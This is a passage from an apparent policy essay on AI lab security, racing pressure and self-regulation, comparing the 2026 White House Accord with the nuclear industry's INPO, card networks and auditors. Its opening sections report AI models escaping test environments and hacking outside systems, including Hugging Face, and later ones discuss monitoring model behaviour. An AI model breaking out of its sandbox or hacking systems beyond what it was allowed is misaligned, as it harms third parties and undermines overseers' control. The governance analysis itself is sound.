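Fear of delay may also have affected how OpenAI tested its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises a New York Times report of 29 September, which revealed that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had already admitted part of this in an August technical report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company said that before its models broke into Hugging Face, it had missed, and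 failed to act on, several signs that they were escaping their test environments.

Those warnings concerned the models' behaviour rather than disloyal staff, but isolated test environments and records of what a model does would also help to catch an employee who used an unreleased model for hacking. Both take engineers' time and can delay experiments, so the episode fits the theory that a race weakens controls that slow research. It doesn't prove the theory, because the executives may have misjudged the danger.

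After the breach, OpenAI accepted some of the delay. It introduced isolated test environments for its more capable models and began monitoring its Astra model's work as an agent during training and evaluation, according to a statement reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. One of Reuters' sources said an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". When Reuters asked about the employees' complaints, a spokesperson said the company invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

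OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A few weeks earlier, AI safety experts had suggested to Fortune (2026) that OpenAI may have broken its own rules, because the models involved in the breach might have crossed a threshold at which its policy required it to pause their development. But OpenAI had also learned a great deal from the breach, which is a legitimate reason to change the rules.

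### Three dismissals

Tighter secrecy can weaken a company's other defences. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outside safety experts under rules that OpenAI was still writing. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI may have made leaks less likely but also discouraged the people best placed to notice a dangerous model or a careless manager from speaking up.

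Wang said in the letter that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that she asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it. The IT department never removed it. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Withdrawing unneeded access takes no research time, so competitive pressure cannot easily excuse the lapse. Regular reviews of access lists, like those at nuclear plants, would probably have caught it.

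David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the same time. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Trial and error works for a product that engineers can fix after release, but it is a poor way to protect model weights.

### What a control costs in a race

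Suppose that a control, such as waiting for a second approval, slows a company's research by 5 per cent. The company then loses 0.6 months' worth of research a year. If it starts three months ahead of its nearest rival, the rival adopts no such control and nothing else changes, the control uses up a fifth of the original lead each year.

Several controls together can use it up quickly. The table assumes that each one takes 5 per cent of whatever speed the others leave.

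| Number of controls | Research speed left | Months lost in a year | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.6 | 5 years |
| 2 | 90% | 1.2 | 2 years 7 months |
| 3 | 86% | 1.7 | 1 year 9 months |
| 5 | 77% | 2.7 | 1 year 1 month |
| 10 | 60% | 4.8 | 7½ months |

The 5 per cent is invented, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of the burden such controls impose. A three-month lead is plausible, since OpenAI has said that some freely downloadable models are only a few months behind the best at hacking, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

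A control can also protect the lead. If a theft let the rival catch up, the company would lose its three-month lead. A control that slows research by 0.6 months a year is therefore worth having, on this measure alone, if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points. For a door lock that slows research by 0.1 per cent, the threshold is 0.4 points. This may be why OpenAI installed biometric controls while leaving most of its code in a shared repository.

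By the same measure, a control that only stops staff from using a model against outsiders is never worth having, because it does not help the company stay ahead of its competitors.

The value of preventing theft also depends on how common theft is. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told The Washington Times that American labs should not skimp on security to stay ahead of China, because thieves were routinely taking their work and the labs had no lead to protect. If he is right, even fairly slow controls could be worth the delay. He gave the newspaper no figures for how often such thefts happen.

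If a rule binds both companies, the leader loses no ground. If both work at 95 per cent of full speed, the rival needs about 3.2 months to do the three months' worth of research that separates them. With five controls each, it needs 3.9 months. Both companies reach any given result later, which is a disadvantage for them and their customers. A company that already has the control gains from the rule, since its rival must now slow down too.

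The rule removes the competitive disadvantage only among the companies it covers. An American law would not slow a Chinese developer, so American companies would still lose ground to it. The rule also has to be enforceable. A company that suspects its rival of cheating faces the same competitive pressure as it would without the rule, whether the rule comes from Congress or from an agreement among the companies.

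### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a similar trade-off mathematically. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability level, *c*, and chooses a caution level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so each unit of caution cancels out a unit of capability. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

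Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader's caution equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more cautious, the second team would gain by cutting its own caution to overtake. Suppose full caution would delay a team by twelve months and the leader is three months ahead, a lead of 0.25. If *e* is 1, the leader chooses a caution of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, the chance falls to 50 per cent. If *e* is 0.25 or less, the leader chooses full caution.

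In the model, adding teams also makes the race more dangerous. Giving teams more information can too, because they cut their caution when they know the race is close. A minimum level of caution for every team, like the shared rule in the example above, would reduce the danger without changing the order in which they finish.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the race has one finish line and one winner, that the teams choose their level of caution only once, and that every precaution slows them down. Real AI companies release new models every few months, can change their controls between releases, and can adopt some useful controls with almost no delay. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a disloyal employee at the company in second place could also do serious harm.

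In the model, the teams also cannot steal from one another, so it leaves out the fear of theft that apparently led OpenAI to tighten its security in 2025. It is a better guide to controls against sabotage and misuse, which protect outsiders more than they protect the company's lead.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Governments also relax their controls when they fear losing a race. In 1943 American officials worried that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. Robert Oppenheimer was running the new Los Alamos laboratory while Army security officers were still investigating him. His wife, his brother and a former girlfriend had all belonged to the Communist Party. In June Boris Pash, who ran Army counterintelligence on the West Coast, recommended replacing him. On 20 July General Groves ordered the officers to clear Oppenheimer "without delay", regardless of what they knew about him, because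 he was "absolutely essential to the project".

Groves made much the same judgement about Oppenheimer that an AI executive might make about a brilliant recruit whose trustworthiness is in doubt. He seems to have been right, since historians who have studied Soviet intelligence records have found no convincing evidence that Oppenheimer was a spy.

Other shortcuts turned out worse. Groves accepted the British government's assurances about Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came over with a British team and later gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Groves also wanted scientists to know only what their own work required, but at Los Alamos he reluctantly let Oppenheimer hold regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed the whole project, because they sped up the work.

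But the Army could offset some of the risk. Its agents followed Oppenheimer, opened his mail and listened to his telephone calls, none of which slowed work on the bomb. An AI company that waived its vetting rules for an essential researcher could read the logs of its own systems, but it could not lawfully do what the Army did.

The waiver also did not last long after the emergency ended. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, after a hearing so unfair that the Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022. At the hearing, Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the Atomic Energy Act as he now understood it. He had made his exception for a war that ended two years later, but AI companies do not know how long their race will last.

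## The nuclear industry's INPO and the White House Accord: companies policing one another

A rule that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of being careful. Companies do not necessarily need a government to write such a rule, since they could agree on one themselves and punish whoever breaks it. This is called private ordering, in which private parties make rules and enforce them through contract, reputation, insurance or exclusion rather than turning first to a court or regulator. American nuclear power companies have policed one another since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to police themselves but set no penalty for failing to do so.

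### Diamond dealers and hostages

The best-known study of private ordering, Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), describes New York's Diamond Dealers Club, whose members hand one another valuable stones and seal sales with a handshake. A thief can easily hide a diamond, and a court might take years to order payment. Members must therefore bring disputes to the club's own arbitrators, and the club can fine or suspend anyone who goes to court instead. If a member refuses to pay an award, the club posts that person's name and picture where members trade and alerts diamond exchanges in other countries. Few dealers will then do business with the defaulter. The state still has a role, since New York courts will enforce the club's awards.

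Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) explains how companies can make promises believable without relying on courts. One company gives the other a "hostage", such as a deposit, which it will lose if it breaks its word. A good hostage is valuable to the giver but not to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should hand over the plainer one.

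Leaving aside conscience and criminal law, the threat of exclusion deters a member from cheating if the gain, *g*, is less than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the others find out and *L* is the future profit the member would lose by being excluded. Suppose a dealer could keep a stone worth $500,000 but would lose $2 million in future profit if excluded. The dealer does better by staying honest if the others have more than a 25 per cent chance of finding out. But a dealer who is about to retire, and expects only $300,000 more in profits, would gain by cheating even if the others were certain to find out.

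Private enforcement therefore works best where people expect to keep dealing with one another, can see breaches, and lose a lot if the others exclude them.

### How INPO inspects its members

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and before the end of the year the power companies had founded INPO. They knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO, refers to this shared danger. Federal law also makes the companies share the cost of a serious accident. If the damage exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, every operator in the country must contribute, with a limit of more than $150 million for each of its reactors.

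According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the companies gave INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members". Traditionally, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each plant every two years or so. Some worked for INPO and others for different power companies, so they knew the job they were watching. INPO also monitors plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO explained that the organization collects data on anything from single components to a plant's monthly power output, and that companies can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry.

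INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of the other companies at a meeting they must attend. An executive with a bad grade has to face peers who run the same kind of plant and know the usual excuses. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, chairman of the company that owned the Cook nuclear plant in Michigan, said he always knew what was going on at the plant's two reactors but was less clear about two of his coal-fired units.

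Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient with its members, although NRC inspectors can read its reports.

A bad grade can cost money as well. The companies own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which reportedly insures only plants that belong to INPO and charges less to those with better grades. Federal rules generally require a plant to carry about $1 billion in property insurance, so a plant that lost its coverage might have to shut down. INPO's threat to exclude a member therefore gets much of its force from federal rules.

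### Peach Bottom

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure on its own. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the early and mid-1980s and took its concerns to the leaders of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, but little changed. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

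The company then wrote a recovery plan. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's directors that its management had not really changed, and called the affair an embarrassment to the industry. Within months the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The NRC later fined the company $1.25 million. The plant's other owners went to court over the shutdown. Chief Judge Gerry called the dispute "a clash among powerful business interests" with a long history of cooperation.

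INPO had been right about Peach Bottom for years but could not make the company act until the NRC closed the plant. INPO then helped to force out the company's top two executives, which a fine alone might not have done. This could matter for AI companies, where the chief executive may be the most powerful insider. INPO succeeded because the company was already losing money on the closed plant, which gave its directors good reason to listen.

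INPO's wider record is hard to judge because the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a paper from NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits the power companies, the NRC and INPO together for better performance. According to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, NRC chair Ho Nieh says that today's high levels of safety are possible because of INPO. But neither the NRC nor INPO noticed in time that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio. Workers found the hole in 2002, when only a thin steel lining still held back the reactor's cooling water.

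Other industries have tried to copy INPO. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Bob Graham, co-chair of the commission that investigated it, urged oil companies to set up a similar body to "complement effective governmental regulation" (NEI Nuclear Notes, 2011). The commission wanted this body to be independent, but the companies created it in 2011 inside their own lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute.

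### What the AI companies signed

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The one-page text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments.

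The signatories listed four layers of control but gave no dates. In December the six companies, with SpaceX now in place of its subsidiary xAI, agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. The table combines the Accord's text, as reproduced in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), with the dates in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

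| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December |
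| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes. The deadlines are also voluntary, and Stan adds that there is no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

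Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the Treasury Department. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he objects that the signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words, he says, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. He is a little harsh, because the signatories also wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this". He also wrote before the companies agreed on the December deadlines, which are easier to check. But he is right that nothing in the text lets anyone compel a company to comply.

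The Accord may require little that is new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the Accord's practices, and that their existing safeguards had not always worked.

### Whether the Accord covers insiders

The Accord does not mention employees, vetting, access to model weights or theft. Its controls are meant to catch a model that behaves dangerously, and the December deadlines also concern "model safety".

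Some of these controls might still catch an insider by accident. A system that monitors for models hacking into other computers could detect an engineer using an unreleased model to attack a bank. But the signatories wrote only about models that hack in "unintended ways", and the engineer would intend the attack. An auditor might also ask which insiders can switch off the monitoring, but a company could leave that question out of the audit.

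The companies could add insider controls later, since they promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A rule that nobody may access model weights alone would be easy to write. Nuclear companies have not had to agree on such a rule through INPO, because the NRC already imposes vetting and access rules on every plant. INPO mainly reviews how well companies run their plants, so its success is weaker evidence that competitors can police insiders without a government.

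### INPO and the Accord against the theory

| Condition | INPO | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | Met: plants run for decades and cannot move | Partly met: the companies keep dealing with one another, but they are in a race |
| Visible breaches | Mostly met: staff from other companies inspect, and chief executives see the grades | Barely met: outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor but perhaps not what the auditor finds |
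| Costly exclusion | Met for existing plants, through insurance and the NRC | Not met: there is no membership to lose |

Nuclear operators expect to need one another's goodwill for decades. When they founded INPO, most sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by state regulators. A company that spent more on safety lost no customers to its neighbours and could usually recover the cost through its rates. It also gave up little competitive advantage by letting a neighbour's engineers inspect its control room.

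The AI companies also depend on one another. Nvidia sells chips to the others, and Google rents computing power to Anthropic. But they compete for the same customers and staff, and none would welcome a rival's engineers seeing how it trains its models. Some of their leaders expect that whoever first automates AI research will gain a lasting lead. A company that believes this is much like the dealer about to retire, because it cares more about winning now than about future dealings with its rivals.

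Breaches of the Accord will be hard to detect. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the Accord does not require anyone to share the findings with the other signatories, the government or the public. Rivals could notice if a company missed the deadline for hiring an auditor, but without a leak they would not know if it stopped requiring a second person to approve access to its weights. The companies could copy INPO by showing audit results to one another's chief executives in private, but the results might reveal to competitors how a company trains its models.

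The Accord is weakest on exclusion. It created no organisation with members, staff or a budget, so there is nothing to expel a company from.

AI companies also share only some of the consequences of one another's failures. A disaster at one of them could bring strict laws for all, and if a Chinese developer stole one American company's best model, the others would face a stronger competitor too. Smaller failures may help rivals instead. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, customers worried about security could move to another company, and California sued only OpenAI. Congress could make AI companies share the cost of a major accident, as nuclear operators must. This would rely on government authority, but it would give each company a financial reason to watch the others.

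### RAND's comparison of security regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied how American industries from chemicals to health care enforce security standards, and used their findings to compare four approaches for AI. The table's first two rows are the government options discussed in connection with nuclear plants and defence contractors.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
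|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Standards for selling AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers found that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance, and that it works less well if any of these is weak. The Accord has a government task force to lead it and auditors to verify compliance, but its requirements are vague and it has no way to enforce them. It is most like the regime in the last row of the table, with outside audits added.

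Certification by an industry body would go further. Mitch and colleagues sketch a version in which companies choose whether to join but then have to follow the rules. Outside auditors check them, a public register lists those that pass, and the body can suspend or decertify a company and publicise its failure. The researchers expect the standards to be fairly lenient, since strict ones would put companies off joining. But they think companies might comply more sincerely with rules they had helped to write than with rules imposed by a government.

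Only one of the regimes examined is run by industry alone, and it is much tougher than the Accord. Visa, Mastercard and the other big card networks require every business that handles card numbers to meet a common security standard, PCI DSS. They enforce it by contract, through the banks that process card payments. A business that falls short can be fined or lose the ability to take cards.

The card standard also requires businesses to limit card data to people who need it for their jobs, and to screen staff before giving them access. So competitors can agree on insider controls, at least when fraud by one business's staff costs the others money.

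The card networks could punish Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor, severely after a data breach, but an audit had not prevented the breach. An assessor had certified the company as compliant in 2008, around the time that hackers were stealing data from millions of cards. In 2009 Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies until it passed a new assessment. Heartland later agreed to pay up to $60 million to settle claims by banks that had issued Visa cards.

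Visa has this power because few businesses can survive without taking cards. An outside enforcer of AI standards would have to control something AI companies need just as badly.

### Insurers, cloud providers and investors

An insurer has a reason to check a company's controls, because it pays when they fail. It could refuse to cover an AI company that let one person acting alone access its model weights, or charge that company more. But no general federal law requires AI companies to carry insurance, so a company that disliked the terms could go without it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of at most about $300 million for new kinds of AI risk. Investors valued the company at $852 billion the following March, so the threat of losing such a small amount of cover would have little effect.

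Standard insurance is also poorly suited to the insider problem. Policies against dishonest employees usually cover stolen money and goods but exclude trade secrets, which would probably include model weights. An insurer is most likely to help where an insider could harm outsiders who might then sue.

The insurance market is starting to develop its own standards. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, published an audit framework in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms, according to Deutscher. The framework mainly covers AI products that businesses use, not the staff of the companies that train the models. AIUC and an accountants' association now sell a combined service that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. Such certificates could gradually become hard to do without if large customers insisted on them.

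Cloud providers have more power. An AI company without its own data centres cannot train a model or serve customers if its provider cuts it off. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, within days of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and a federal judge refused to order it to restore the service. A cloud provider could also write insider controls into its contracts, such as storing weights so that no single employee of the customer could copy them.

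But Parler was a small customer, whereas Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which was also investing in it. A provider that cut off such a customer would lose revenue and damage its own investment. If Google cut off an AI company, it would also be disciplining a competitor, which might suspect it of using security as an excuse. Google and Meta have their own data centres, so no outside provider could threaten to cut them off. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, did not sign the Accord.

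Nvidia did sign, and almost every AI company wants its chips. Nvidia could in theory refuse to sell them to a company with poor controls, but it would be turning away some of its biggest customers, and it has agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Investors can be decisive, though not necessarily in favour of caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, doubt about a share sale gave employees a reason to demand his return. An investor who fears theft may ask who has access to the model weights before investing. Investors have less leverage once a company has their money, and at Anthropic outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Investors also gain little from controls that mainly protect outsiders.

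### Speed, expertise and the auditors

The Accord's defenders can point out that it produced deadlines quickly. If the companies keep to them, all six will have hired outside auditors more than a year before Illinois starts requiring annual audits in 2028. IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called for a slowdown in AI development, also described it as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports.

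Companies also know their own systems better than officials do. A rule that every signatory helped to write is less likely to require something impossible, and the signatories can revise it in weeks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain open. The administration also prefers this approach. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

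Speed is less useful if the auditors are not independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge them, or keep the riskiest subjects out of the audit. Two companies could both claim to have met the commitment even if their audits differed greatly in quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so rules that favoured accredited auditors would probably bring it business. But the Accord's single sentence on outside auditors does leave these points undefined.

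Desai notes that auditors have spent decades setting standards for their own profession. Those standards did not prevent the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, which gave it good reason not to upset Enron. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for the listed companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect the auditors. Private auditors were more believable once that board was checking them.

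Even an independent evaluator can assess only what the company agrees to show. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. To check insider controls, an auditor would need the access logs, the list of people who can reach the weights, and permission to test whether one of them could copy the weights unnoticed, none of which the Accord guarantees.

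Martin's main objection is that a promise does not change companies' financial incentives. They will shift staff and computing power from capability to safety only if safety failures cost them more than slowing down would. He points out that Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, while its revenue grew more than tenfold. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Peach Bottom supports this view, since INPO's warnings had little effect until the NRC closed the plant.

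### A company that leaves

If one of the six companies decided that its audits took too long, it could withdraw from the Accord without owing the others a fee or deposit, and they would have no arbitrator to complain to. They could criticise it in public, and some customers might care. A company that claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it could be sued for deceiving the public, but one that left openly would avoid that risk.

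The government could still retaliate. A company thinking of leaving the Accord might be deterred by the June export order to Anthropic and the Commerce Department's later warning to uncooperative developers. If so, state power would be keeping the company in the Accord, but without the published rules that make the NRC's power predictable.

INPO now faces a similar problem with newcomers. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining. TerraPower, which is developing a new kind of reactor, has joined, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. Start-ups have some reason to hesitate. The reactor designer Jack Devanney argues that the big utilities control INPO and do not welcome new competition, and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. If the NRC licenses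 start-ups that stay out, and insurers cover them, membership will become much less valuable and INPO's threats will weaken.

A stronger AI body could give members a reason to stay by sharing warnings about job applicants with false identities or newly discovered ways of stealing weights, and cutting off any company that left. Losing these warnings would hurt small companies more than Google, which already has a large security staff. It would also make the former member's model easier to steal, which could harm everyone if the thief released it.

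The members could also agree not to sell chips or computing power to a company that left. That would be a severe punishment, but it might be illegal. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that dress makers had unlawfully restrained competition by refusing to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild had its own investigators and tribunal, much like the diamond dealers. The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), where a buying cooperative had expelled a member. It held that such an expulsion is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that businesses need to compete.

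According to the theory of private ordering, exclusion deters cheating only if it harms the excluded company, but under antitrust law, the more it harms a competitor, the more likely a court is to forbid it. Amodei has asked the government to waive antitrust rules so that AI companies can cooperate on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature on the Accord might signal that federal officials would tolerate such cooperation. But a president's signature on a voluntary pledge would not stop state attorneys general or the excluded company from bringing their own antitrust suits.
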